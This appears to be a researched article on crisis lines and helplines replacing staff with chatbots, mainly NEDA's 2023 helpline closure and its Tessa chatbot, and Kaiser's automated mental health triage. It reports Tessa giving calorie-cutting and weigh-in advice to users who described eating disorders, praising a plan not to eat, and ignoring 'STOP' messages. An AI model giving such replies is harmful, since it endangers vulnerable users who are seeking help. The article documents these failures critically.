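# Lessons from replacing human crisis and support staff with chatbots

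## Helplines, crisis lines and the chatbots offered in their place

Helplines give information, peer support and referrals by phone, text or online chat. Charities, health systems and governments run them for eating disorders, depression, the mental health of new mothers and many other needs, often with volunteers answering. Since 2022, some of these organisations have passed part of that work to chatbots. The best-known case is the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which closed its helpline in 2023 while promoting a chatbot called Tessa. How much users lose in such a change depends on what the staff and volunteers did and how the chatbot produces its replies.

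### What a crisis line has to do

A crisis line is a service whose responders are trained to assess immediate danger, such as suicide risk, and can bring in emergency help. In everyday usage, people often don't distinguish it from a helpline. The online directory Find A Helpline treats "helpline", "hotline" and "crisis line" as synonyms in *What to expect when contacting a helpline*. In *Crisis lines and helplines are not the same*, the psychiatrist Adjoa Smalls-Mantey (2022) wrote that a crisis line is for someone in imminent danger, while a helpline is for someone looking for support or nearby services. She placed the "warm line", where volunteers with experience of mental illness simply listen, between the two. Some US states have a single number for all three services.

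The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis line, is a network of more than 200 independently run centres that people reach by calling or texting 988. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. They must find out whether the person has thought of suicide in the past few days or done anything to harm themselves today. A supplemental guide, the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), recommends asking within about the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat. If the person reports suicidal thoughts, the counsellor then does a safety assessment, which covers their desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever is keeping them from acting on those thoughts.

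The guide defines "imminent risk" as a judgement that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future if nobody acts. The counsellor then tries to agree on a plan with the person, using the least invasive means that will keep them safe. If that fails, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must ask for emergency services, with or without the person's consent, and then confirm that those services made contact.

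Counsellors on the 988 crisis line seldom send emergency services. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reported figures from Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that administers the network. Of nearly two million calls between 2019 and 2023, about 2% led to a dispatch of emergency services and about 1% to a dispatch without consent. Only a fraction of the centres supplied data, and Vibrant's research director cautioned that the numbers "may not be perfect". Dispatches were much more common among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. A quarter of them received emergency help with their consent and another quarter without it. Counsellors cannot see exactly where a caller is, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the call.

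Centres also have to qualify before they take any contacts. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) call for outside accreditation, liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence, and training that every counsellor must pass before handling conversations alone. A centre may not let an untrained receptionist answer, and it may not make callers press a key to reach its staff, although the national number does open with a menu of services. Centres must offer anyone with current suicidal thoughts two follow-up conversations, the first within 24 to 72 hours.

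A helpline may have none of this. "We are not a crisis line," NEDA's managers wrote to their volunteers in March 2023, in an email reported in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Yet one of those volunteers recalled a conversation with a suicidal girl who said she was 11. People in danger contact whichever service they have found, so a helpline needs a way to pass them on. Smalls-Mantey described how staff at the National Alliance on Mental Illness HelpLine attempt a "warm transfer" when they find a caller at imminent risk, staying on the line while they connect the caller to a crisis worker. The equivalent for a chatbot is a hand-off, in which a human responder takes charge of the user.

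### Volunteers in front, paid staff behind

On many lines, most of the people answering are volunteers, supported by a much smaller paid staff. NEDA told reporters that its helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any one time. Abbie Harper, one of the paid associates, explained in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that she and her colleagues answered some contacts themselves but mainly trained and supervised the volunteers. They also monitored every emergency on the line and took over the conversation if they had to.

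Crisis lines can work the same way. Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, asks its volunteers to complete about 15 hours of training, according to its *The Life-Changing Impact of Volunteering*, and puts a trained supervisor on every shift. Supervisors handle the hardest cases, according to the recruitment notice *Crisis Counselor Supervisor (PRN) Hiring Event*. These include "active rescues", in which emergency services go to the texter, and legally required reports, such as those of child abuse. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports that volunteers supported more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025.

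Volunteers can do crisis work if they are trained for it and can always reach somebody with authority. The 988 policy requires a supervisor to be available during all hours of operation, and an experienced colleague of the same rank does not count as one. NEDA's vice president Lauren Smolar said that its volunteers had no crisis training. A chatbot may take over the volunteers' side of the conversation, but any plan to use one still has to name someone to do the supervisors' work of noticing an emergency and stepping in.

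Software already does some of the work on lines that people answer. The Social Science Research Council describes crisis platforms that use automated risk assessments to triage the people contacting them, which means deciding how urgent each case is and where the person goes next. When software only sorts the queue, a counsellor still has the conversation. In a replacement, the organisation withdraws a task from people and directs those who need it to a machine.

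### Three ways to produce a reply

The simplest chatbot follows a fixed script. Its designers write its responses in advance, and the user goes through them in order, though a yes or no answer sometimes determines which comes next.

A matching chatbot searches the user's message for keywords, or uses a statistical model to sort it into one of a list of expected intentions, and then sends the prewritten answer attached to that keyword or intention. ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, used keywords. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives the example of a user who mentioned problems with their mother and was asked to say more about her. Weizenbaum was surprised that users found ELIZA comforting.

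Scripted and matching programs both count as rule-based chatbots because they can send only replies that somebody wrote in advance. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) draw the same boundary in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, and say that a rule-based system cannot generate its own content. A generative chatbot writes a new reply each time using a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, so nobody has read its replies beforehand.

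Many products mix these methods. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) described how they built the course that Tessa delivered, which they called a hybrid. The lessons followed a script, while a separate algorithm judged whether the user's answer was positive or negative and picked a reply accordingly. A crisis module monitored messages for trigger phrases. Newer hybrids put a language model inside a scripted frame, as the mental health app Wysa now does. In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) describe a general shift from rule-based to generative chatbots. They see the 2025 closure of Woebot, a largely scripted therapy app and a pioneer of the field, as part of that shift.

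To see how the methods differ, suppose a charity's chatbot is taking a user through a short course on eating habits and has just asked for one small, healthy goal for the week. The user types, "Skip dinner. I'm only hurting myself when I eat."

A scripted chatbot that gives the same praise after any answer can end up praising a harmful one. When Tessa asked for a healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the program suggested taking a moment for a pat on the back. Chan and colleagues changed the line to thank users for thinking about the question. This removed the praise, but they acknowledged that the program still didn't address the user's plan not to eat.

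A program that matches messages against a list of danger phrases will ask about suicide when a user writes "hurting myself", as a 988 counsellor would have to. But if the user meant skipping dinners and answers no, the program has no entry for that and returns to the lesson without mentioning it. In a worse case from the Tessa transcripts, a user wrote of "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about bodies. This triggered the crisis module, and the exchange looped until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left for good. Matching can also miss a warning sign without raising any alarm, as when a user writes of wanting to fade away, which is not on the list.

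A generative program works from the whole message, and a good one will probably respond to the worry in it, ask a gentle question and suggest talking to someone. That is easily the best of the three replies. But the same program may also accept the goal without question and write a friendly plan for an early last meal. The plan may include a daily calorie figure that no clinician chose, and it would read as smoothly as the good advice.

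How often this happens depends on the model and the kind of crisis. Golden and Aboujaoude cite an evaluation in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, while licensed therapists responded appropriately to 93% of them. In a separate test of five general-purpose models on crisis messages, harmful replies were rare. But even if only one conversation in a thousand went badly wrong, a line with Crisis Text Line's volume would have about 1,500 such conversations a year.

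Staff can read every possible reply from a rule-based chatbot before launch, but they cannot know which messages those replies will answer. If the chatbot is generative, they cannot read its replies in advance either.

### What a chatbot offers and what it lacks

Chatbots understandably appeal to overstretched services. The 988 network has been taking more than 600,000 contacts a month, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the average wait for a text reply ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. State officials told the auditors that stress, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours made counsellors hard to recruit and keep. Waits can be far longer at smaller services. NEDA said its helpline could not respond immediately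 to 46% of first contacts and could take 6 to 11 days to reply to a message.

A chatbot is available at any hour without a wait, and each additional user costs little. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the conversations of 2,409 users, or about a minute and a half per user, excluding meetings and repairs. There is a large unmet need for low-cost help. Fewer than a fifth of people who develop an eating disorder get treatment. Some people also prefer a machine. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. About a third said no professional or friend was available at the time, and about a third feared that a person would judge them. Because everyone surveyed had already chosen a chatbot, the results help explain that choice but don't show how common it is.

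A chatbot cannot owe anyone a duty of care, the obligation in law or professional rules to take reasonable steps for the safety of the person being served. That duty has to rest with the organisation that offers the chatbot or the company that runs it. A chatbot can display a crisis number, but to do more it needs a working connection to a person on duty who has the authority to act. It also has no record of last week's conversation, and will not check on someone the next day, unless its makers build in those functions. Human helplines with rotating volunteers have the same problem to some degree, which is one reason for the 988 network's rule on follow-up.

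Someone also has to look after the chatbot once it is running. Often this is a vendor, a company that runs the chatbot on behalf of the organisation whose name it carries. Tessa's vendor was X2AI. The vendor and the organisation both need to keep to the chatbot's intended use, which is the task and users it was designed and tested for. Tessa's course was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, and the trial's screening survey excluded anyone who appeared to have one already.

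People find faults such as the praise for not eating through transcript review, which means reading a chatbot's past conversations to look for harmful or broken replies. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing these reviews even after a program is finished, because repairs can cause new faults. In January 2020 they added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, and the command for leaving the program stopped working. One user kept receiving messages after typing "STOP", "GO AWAY" and "NO MORE MESSAGES". Change control guards against such accidents by requiring a named person to review, test and approve every change to a live system before it takes effect.

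## What happened at the National Eating Disorders Association in 2023

NEDA opened the chatbot Tessa to the public in February 2022, according to Business Insider's *Eating disorder helpline that reportedly planned to fire its human staff* (2023). Tessa ran for fifteen months alongside NEDA's helpline, which dated from 1999. By 1 June 2023 NEDA had shut down both. Staff and management agree on most of what happened in between but disagree about why.

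### Demand doubles

The helpline took phone calls for 46 hours a week and texts for 16, all on weekdays, according to NEDA's contact page in spring 2023. People could also chat with a volunteer on the website. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot* reported that NEDA counted 69,718 requests for help in 2022, or roughly 280 for each day the service was open. News stories often reported this as nearly 70,000 people, but the number of individuals was probably smaller. Katy Meta, a college student who volunteered on the chat, told WHYY that many young users came back repeatedly because they had no other outlet.

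Many of these conversations were not emergencies. Another volunteer, Nicole Rivers, talked with an 11-year-old in Greece who was afraid of getting into trouble for having an eating disorder. Rivers explained the illness and suggested ways for the girl to teach her parents about it.

Contacts to the helpline rose 107% after the pandemic began, according to Abbie Harper, the helpline associate who wrote the staff's account in Labor Notes. Contacts about suicide, self-harm and child protection nearly tripled. She told WHYY that children were at home all the time, sometimes with people who gave them little support. Demand stayed above its earlier level after the lockdowns ended, and the cases remained severe.

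The handful of paid staff and their volunteers, about 200 by some reports, could not keep up. By NEDA's figures, 46% of first contacts got no immediate response, and a reply to a message could take up to 11 days. Staff told reporters they felt overwhelmed and burned out, and more of them left. The associates had already called for hiring and training more people because of the strain, which management later cited as a reason to close the helpline.

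### The union vote and the call of 31 March

In the summer of 2022 the associates petitioned management for adequate staffing, continuing training and opportunities for promotion. Harper wrote that they did not even ask for more money. When NEDA refused to make what they considered meaningful changes, a large majority signed cards in favour of a union. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognise the union voluntarily. NEDA refused, and they turned to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections and investigates complaints against employers.

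According to the NLRB's election docket, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), Local 1101 of the Communications Workers of America petitioned for a vote on 4 January 2023. Five helpline associates were eligible to vote, and supervisors were excluded. The board counted the ballots on 17 March and found four votes for the union, none against and one void ballot. It certified the union on 27 March.

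On Friday, 31 March, NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, told the associates on a call that the organisation was beginning to wind down the helpline, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". Reporters obtained audio of the call, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* The associates would lose their jobs in June.

The volunteers got the news by email the same day. The chief executive, Liz Thompson, wrote that NEDA would make more use of "AI-assisted technology" and offer families "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). She called the move "an evolution, not a revolution". Harper wrote that NEDA offered the volunteers other roles, including testing the chatbot, but no further one-to-one support work. Faith Fischetti,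 one of the volunteers, tried Tessa with questions she knew people asked, and it sent her unrelated links. She wondered why NEDA could not keep both services, with the chatbot screening people at any hour and the helpline offering them someone to talk to.

Sources differ on how many people lost their jobs. WHYY and KFF Health News reported five. Harper wrote that NEDA let go "all four of us", and Sankaran (2023), in *AI chatbot taken down after it gives ‘harmful advice’*, also counted four. Gizmodo and Business Insider referred to six paid staff. The election docket lists five associates as eligible to vote in March, but one may have left before the call two weeks later.

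### Two accounts of the motive

NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with its decision. Most of the reasons its managers gave concerned people in crisis. Many people who made contact were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency, and management said the helpline was never designed for such cases. The volunteers lacked crisis training, and Lauren Smolar, the vice president, said NEDA "really can't accept that kind of responsibility". She thought people in crisis should go to services such as the 988 crisis line.

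The email to volunteers emphasised NEDA's legal obligations. It said that the organisation now counted as a mandated reporter, required by law to report dangers such as self-harm, suicidality and child abuse to the authorities. According to the email, this had changed training and daily work, increased NEDA's legal risk and raised its insurance premiums. Smolar also cited the waits, which she called "frankly unacceptable in 2023".

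NEDA later gave other explanations for closing the helpline. Thompson, quoted by Sankaran, said that the organization had "business reasons" and had spent three years evaluating whether to close it. Sarah Chase, the vice president for communications, told Gizmodo that a telephone service begun in 1999 no longer suited the way people looked for help online.

The associates called the closure retaliation. Harper called it "union busting, plain and simple" and the chatbot a pretext. Her argument rests on the sequence of events. The staff asked for better conditions, management refused, the staff unionized, and four days after the union was certified they learned that they would lose their jobs. She also accused NEDA of refusing to bargain in good faith. She still wrote that technology could help the associates in many parts of their work.

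The timing is good evidence for the workers' account. NEDA made its announcement in the first week that it had a certified union to bargain with. The strain that management described was real, and staff had complained about it too, but it had lasted since 2020 and so cannot explain why the announcement came that week. Thompson's three-year evaluation might explain the timing. It would have begun around mid-2020, two years before the staff's petition. A board paper from 2021 or 2022 would strongly support her account, but news reports from the time cite none. Both sides may also be partly right. A board that already wanted to give up the helpline could have decided to act sooner once it faced negotiations over staffing and training.

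The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) never ruled on whether NEDA had acted lawfully. Local 1101 filed a charge on 3 April 2023, the Monday after the call. The NLRB docket, *NEDA* (2023), lists three allegations: unlawful discharge, refusal to bargain, and changing terms of employment without negotiation. On 8 May an individual filed a separate charge alleging unlawful discipline, which has its own docket, also titled *NEDA* (2023). The board approved the withdrawal of both charges on 31 May, the day before the helpline was due to close, and both cases are now closed. Parties often withdraw charges after a private settlement, and the shared date would fit one, but neither docket gives a reason.

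### The last week of May

NEDA had made no public announcement when Harper's article appeared in early May. The closure became national news on 24 May, when NPR, the US public radio network, reported it. By then, callers to the helpline heard a recorded message that it no longer took calls. People still answered the website's chat, which was to continue until 1 June. The associates said they would keep working until then.

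In the days after the broadcast, NEDA insisted that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline". Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023) quoted a spokesperson who called it "a completely different program offering". Chase told Gizmodo that Tessa took users through a set course and "can't go off script".

Reporters who tried the public version that week found it barely responsive. Gizmodo's reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" and got no answer to either. A message about self-harm did prompt a question about suicidal thoughts. The reporter responded by asking why Tessa had ignored the earlier messages, and the chatbot answered, "That is good to hear", then introduced itself again. Vice's reporter got no reply to "I'm feeling down". Chase said the "fully implemented" version was not yet online.

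Sharon Maxwell, a San Diego eating disorder consultant who had developed an eating disorder as a child and lived with it for years, had a very different conversation with Tessa. She had heard that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa as a prevention resource, and she wanted to see how the chatbot would respond. She published her account on Instagram on Memorial Day, Monday 29 May, when NEDA's helpline was closed for the holiday.

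Maxwell began by asking how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. She told Michigan Public that the chatbot replied with a list of ideas, some about "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it moved on to weight loss. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and that she should aim to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than her body used.

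Tessa also told Maxwell to weigh and measure herself every week and to limit processed and sugary foods, and it offered to explain how to track her calories. Sankaran reported that it suggested where she might get skin callipers, which measure body fat. Maxwell told The Daily Dot that she did not believe she would still be alive if she had used Tessa while she was ill (*‘This robot causes harm’*, 2023).

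Counting calories and checking weight can be part of the illness for a person with an eating disorder. Maxwell acknowledged that much of what Tessa suggested would pass as ordinary diet advice for an adult who needs to lose weight. But she said the chatbot sounded like the Weight Watchers programme she had joined at the age of ten, and that all of Tessa's suggestions had contributed to her own disorder.

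Chase first responded by commenting "This is a flat out lie" under Maxwell's post. According to Maxwell, Chase deleted her comments after receiving screenshots of the conversation.

Other people soon got answers similar to Maxwell's. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, wrote to Tessa that she had gained a lot of weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight because she had an eating disorder. Tessa replied that it was important to approach weight loss in a healthy and sustainable way, and recommended exercise and a balanced diet. When she asked how many calories to cut, it recommended 500 to 1,000 a day and suggested consulting a dietitian or another health professional. It told Jamie Drago, who worked for an eating disorder treatment company, to cut 500 to 750. Conason's exchange was in some ways worse than Maxwell's, because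 she had told the program about her diagnosis and her therapist's advice.

On Tuesday 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent her screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline. It said in a notice that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program" and promised a complete investigation. Thompson said the withdrawal was temporary, until NEDA could fix the "bug". She later blamed the vendor, X2AI, by then renamed Cass, for adding a generative feature without NEDA's knowledge. The vendor replied that the contract covered the change. Both organisations apologised.

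The helpline closed as planned, even though NEDA had withdrawn the chatbot. In a further statement on 7 June, Thompson said the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, but NEDA had announced them in a way that let them "become conflated which caused confusion". She said NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

There is some truth in this. Tessa existed before the union, and its developers had designed it to teach a course, not to answer whoever calls. Some coverage got the order wrong. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), for example, says that NEDA introduced Tessa after the staff decided to unionise. But if the decisions to close the helpline and to offer Tessa were separate, NEDA's own leaders were the first to present them as one. Craddock had announced a "transition to Tessa" to the people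 losing their jobs, and Thompson's email had described a change "from the Helpline to Tessa and our expanded website".

### Harm to users

Nobody has established whether Tessa harmed anyone. The published exchanges about weight loss come from Maxwell, Conason and Drago, who all worked in the field and recognised the advice as dangerous. The news reports include no case of a user who followed it and became ill or relapsed. Such cases could have gone unreported, because someone with an active eating disorder might well have welcomed a calorie target and would have had little reason to complain.

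Even the number of users is uncertain. Thompson told The Daily Dot that more than 2,500 people had chatted with Tessa, and told Business Insider that 5,289 had used it between February 2022 and May 2023. Neither figure shows how many people asked it about food or weight, or how many of them had an eating disorder. Thompson also said that NEDA had seen no such messages from earlier users, although it had passed on a complaint about the chatbot's snack advice in October 2022. The stored conversations could show how often Tessa gave dieting advice, but neither NEDA nor the vendor gave a count in their public statements that spring.

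Far more people stood to lose from the closing of the helpline. It had been taking about 5,800 requests a month, while Tessa averaged about 350 users on the higher of Thompson's figures. Even allowing for repeat contacts, the helpline reached many times more people. Nobody appears to have tracked what happened to them after it closed. Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorders charity in Massachusetts and had made the complaint about snacks, asked NEDA, "what are you doing with all those people?"

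### Where people went

Another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, acquired NEDA's old telephone number and redirected it to its own helpline, where licensed therapists answer. The Alliance's *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (November 2023) reported 75% more calls than a year earlier. The Alliance had lengthened the helpline's hours and hired more therapists to cope.

The callers had changed too. At the start of 2023, 51% were relatives or friends of someone with an eating disorder. By November, 48% were people seeking help for themselves, and nearly a third of those seeking help were under 18. Some had presumably dialled NEDA's number. But Meta, TikTok and Snapchat also began referring users mainly to the Alliance that year, and it did not say how much of the increase came from each source. It also gave no total number of calls, so its figures cannot show what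 share of NEDA's former users called it.

As of October 2026, NEDA's home page lists neither the helpline nor Tessa among its services. *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, a University of North Carolina page for staff and students, describes the helpline as discontinued and directs anyone who wants to speak to a therapist by phone to the Alliance. NEDA now offers a directory of treatment providers, educational material and free or low-cost support groups. It gives most prominence to an online screening questionnaire that estimates a person's risk and points to further resources. More than 110,000 people completed the questionnaire in 2024, by NEDA's count, and in October 2026 the organisation built a national awareness day around it.

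NEDA refers people who want to talk to someone to other organizations. By April 2025, NEDA's *Get Help* page listed the Alliance's helpline, one run by a charity called ANAD, and another for people who have both diabetes and an eating disorder. NEDA stated there that it did not endorse any of them. The HHS Office on Women's Health (2026), part of the US health department, recommended the Alliance and ANAD during that year's awareness week.

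The two lines' published hours run from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. This gives callers 65 hours a week in which to try to reach a person, compared with 46 on NEDA's old phone line, though published hours don't show how long callers wait. People who would rather type have lost more, because NEDA's page gives only phone numbers for the eating disorder helplines. For texting, it refers people in crisis to 988 and Crisis Text Line, neither of which specialises in eating disorders.

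## When does a chatbot replace staff?

NEDA told reporters that Tessa was not a replacement for its helpline, but the people who staffed the helpline said it was. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a health system with about 4.6 million patients in Northern California, have had a similar argument with their employer since 2024. These disagreements are partly about what "replacement" means. Some people use it to mean that somebody lost a job, others that a service disappeared, and others only that software now does something a person used to do.

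A chatbot replaces staff when an organisation stops having people do a task and users have to go to the chatbot instead. If staff still do the task, the chatbot is an additional option, and if nothing takes over from them, the service has closed. This definition includes cases where everyone keeps their job but nobody does the old task any more, which a count of redundancies would miss.

### Five arrangements often confused with replacement

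Many chatbots are offered alongside staff. NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) describes Limbic Care, a chatbot from the UK company Limbic that offers techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. A patient who can't sleep at three in the morning can open it through their health system's website, and they still have their therapist. Tessa was also offered this way for its first year, when people could choose between the chatbot and NEDA's volunteers.

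An automated first assessment is harder to classify, because people used to do triage. Rogers Behavioral Health, which treats mental illness and addiction in ten US states, has used an intake chatbot and a voice agent from Limbic. A Rogers spokesperson quoted in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) said that only licensed clinicians decide on admission, placement and treatment. If so, Rogers automated information gathering and left those decisions to its staff.

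But those clinicians depend on the information the software gathers. Kate Zolandz, a former Rogers therapist, noticed that patients did not appear to be screened for past aggression after Rogers introduced Limbic. Erin Quinlan, who works at a Rogers centre in Wisconsin, described a patient at severe risk of suicide who was placed in the lowest level of care in her building. The article appeared during a union dispute at Rogers and doesn't report how often patients were wrongly placed before the change, so it cannot show that Limbic caused wrong placements.

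Software can also suggest wording to a human responder, who reads the draft, changes it if necessary and sends it. The responder is still conducting the conversation only if they have time to read the drafts. If a manager doubles the number of conversations each person handles because drafting is quicker, responders may start approving messages unread, and the software is then effectively doing their job.

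Software that helps with paperwork doesn't take over the therapist's conversation with the patient. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that nearly 40 products now transcribe sessions or support record-keeping in other ways. Therapists and managers may disagree about how to use the time this saves. In AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*, Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward, complained that management wanted to cut the time for notes and messages so that clinicians would see more patients, for less time each.

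Some chatbots simulate the caller rather than the counsellor. The Trevor Project, a US charity for LGBTQ young people, introduced one in 2021 that simulates a teenager in distress so that trainee counsellors can practise. Nobody in need talks to it, so a bad reply does very little harm.

Wright said in April 2026 that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. She may well be right, but an employer can give a task to AI without cutting jobs.

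### Three tests, applied to NEDA

To tell replacement from these other arrangements, it helps to ask whether users can still reach a person, who handles what the chatbot cannot, and whether the staff positions were kept.

The person available alongside the chatbot must be able to do the task that the organisation withdrew. A receptionist who books appointments cannot replace a clinician if the caller needs an assessment. Whoever handles the difficult cases must be on duty and know that the job is theirs. A post counts as kept only if its holder still does the old task.

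The tests don't depend on motive, so they can be applied to NEDA's claim that it made two separate decisions, one about the helpline and one about Tessa. Even if the board would have closed the helpline without a chatbot, users could not reach a person at NEDA from 1 June 2023. Tessa could show a crisis number, but NEDA had nobody on duty to take over a conversation, and the associates' posts no longer existed. The chair and the chief executive had both described the change as a move from the helpline to Tessa, so NEDA had planned a replacement even if it made two decisions.

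NEDA had a better argument when it said that Tessa was a different kind of programme. Tessa could not explain an illness to a frightened 11-year-old or find her a clinic. But an organisation can still direct people to a machine that cannot do the task, which leaves them worse off than if it could. NEDA withdrew Tessa before the plan took full effect.

### How Kaiser changed its mental health intake

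At Kaiser the outcome is less clear, because no therapist has lost a job. Kaiser insures and treats its members, who need its referral to get therapy that their plan covers. Until 2023 that referral usually followed a phone call with a triage clinician. According to a complaint that the therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, filed with California's health plan regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care, these clinicians were licensed psychologists, social workers and family therapists (NUHW, 2025). They spent 10 to 15 minutes with each new patient, taking a brief history, asking about self-harm and harm to others, and making a preliminary diagnosis. They then sent the patient to an emergency room, to an urgent appointment within 48 hours or to an ordinary one within ten business days. Therapists new to triage watched an experienced colleague for four weeks and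 generally needed a year to become fully competent.

In January 2024 Kaiser set up a single mental health phone line and staffed it with clerks, whom it calls telephone service representatives. The job requires a high school diploma. The clerks ask one to four scripted questions, depending on the patient's answers, and calls typically last less than three minutes. If a patient reports thoughts of harming themselves or somebody else, the clerk transfers the call to licensed clinicians at a regional centre. Otherwise the clerk books an appointment or refers the patient to a class, a treatment programme or an outside company that provides therapy by video.

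The union's complaint includes a therapist's report from March 2025 about one of these calls. The patient had taken an overdose less than two weeks before phoning. The scripted question was about thoughts of self-harm "currently or in the last 5 days", and the patient answered no. The clerk booked an intake appointment more than a week away. Minutes into that appointment, the therapist had to place the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and an ambulance took them to hospital.

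A person answered that call, so a machine had not replaced staff. But the clerk lacked the clinical training to ask a further question, and the outcome depended on a written script, much as it would with a rule-based chatbot. A triage clinician might also have missed the overdose, but would at least have had ten more minutes and the authority to ask why the patient had called.

The best-known figure in the dispute comes from Kaiser's medical centre in Walnut Creek, where the triage team shrank from nine clinicians to three. Both NPR and Romeo got the figure from Harimandir Khalsa, one of the three remaining clinicians. She told NPR that the telephone representatives now did the work, while Romeo, whose outlet discloses funding from the union, wrote that some of it had gone to automated and algorithmic tools. The cut is therefore weak evidence about AI and better evidence that Kaiser took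 triage away from clinicians.

Kaiser did not dismiss the clinicians who left triage. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland who had done triage since 2019, said that Kaiser moved her to other duties in May 2025. In a message to staff, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said that it had never had a reduction in force among its mental health clinicians in Northern California, and that it had 25% more of them than five years earlier. This is compatible with what the therapists report, because Kaiser can employ more clinicians overall while assigning fewer of them to triage.

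There is a serious case for moving clinicians out of triage. Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day, at 10 to 15 minutes each, or between four and six hours in total. If the six clinicians who left her team had similar days, the change freed roughly 24 to 35 hours of their time each working day. Kaiser has long been short of clinicians' time. In 2023 it agreed to a $50 million fine and $150 million of investment after the state found serious delays in its mental health care. Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026), a progress report to the regulator, describes a new "front door" with fewer steps before treatment and the option of booking a first appointment online. A patient who already knows that they want ordinary therapy might well prefer that to a triage call.

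### Four test runs of the questionnaire

A few weeks before the new phone line opened, Kaiser had introduced another way to seek care, the "e-visit". This is a multiple-choice questionnaire on its website for members who believe they have anxiety or depression, and it comes closest to a machine taking over triage. In a further complaint, dated 20 July 2026, NUHW (2026) reported the results of four e-visits completed that spring with answers of different severity.

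The questionnaire combines eight of the nine items in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression, with all seven items in the GAD-7, a similar one for anxiety. Each answer scores from 0, if the person has not had the problem in the past two weeks, to 3, if they have had it nearly every day. The highest possible scores are therefore 24 for depression and 21 for anxiety.

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the e-visit offered |
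|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, health classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company, Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | The same virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

The person in the last row answered "nearly every day" to every question. The e-visit offered links for booking a first appointment but didn't indicate how soon it should be. The person with the lowest scores never saw most of the questionnaire, because it ended after the first four questions. That saves time for someone who is basically well, but Marcucci-Morris pointed out that people with depression often play down their symptoms. Anyone who does so on the first page will get a list of apps and classes.

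The missing PHQ-9 item is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Kaiser instead uses the opening page to tell people with such thoughts to phone their local mental health clinic, or 911 in an emergency. It thus relies on patients to recognise their own danger and leave the questionnaire, whereas the 988 crisis line requires its counsellors to ask everyone about suicidal thoughts.

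Four runs are enough to show how the page behaves, but not what happens to patients afterwards. In a blog post about its e-visits, which cover around 30 health concerns, Kaiser said that a health care professional reviews the answers and that the member gets a reply within four hours. The union's screenshots show recommendations arriving within seconds. Both could be true if a clinician looks at the answers later, but by then the patient may already have booked something or given up. Kaiser's spokesperson gave CalMatters no further details of how the tool works (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026).

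### Kaiser's denial

Kaiser says AI "does not replace human assessment" and "does not make care decisions". It told CalMatters that the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity. Kaiser was evaluating Limbic's software in spring 2026 but told NPR that it wasn't using the software.

The denial may be accurate about AI. The union quotes the phrase "built-in logic and algorithm" from Kaiser's own description of the intake system, and a rule that adds up fifteen answers and compares the total with a threshold is not AI in the everyday sense. This makes little difference to patients, because a machine has still done the triage if a fixed rule decides what they can book and no clinician has looked at their answers.

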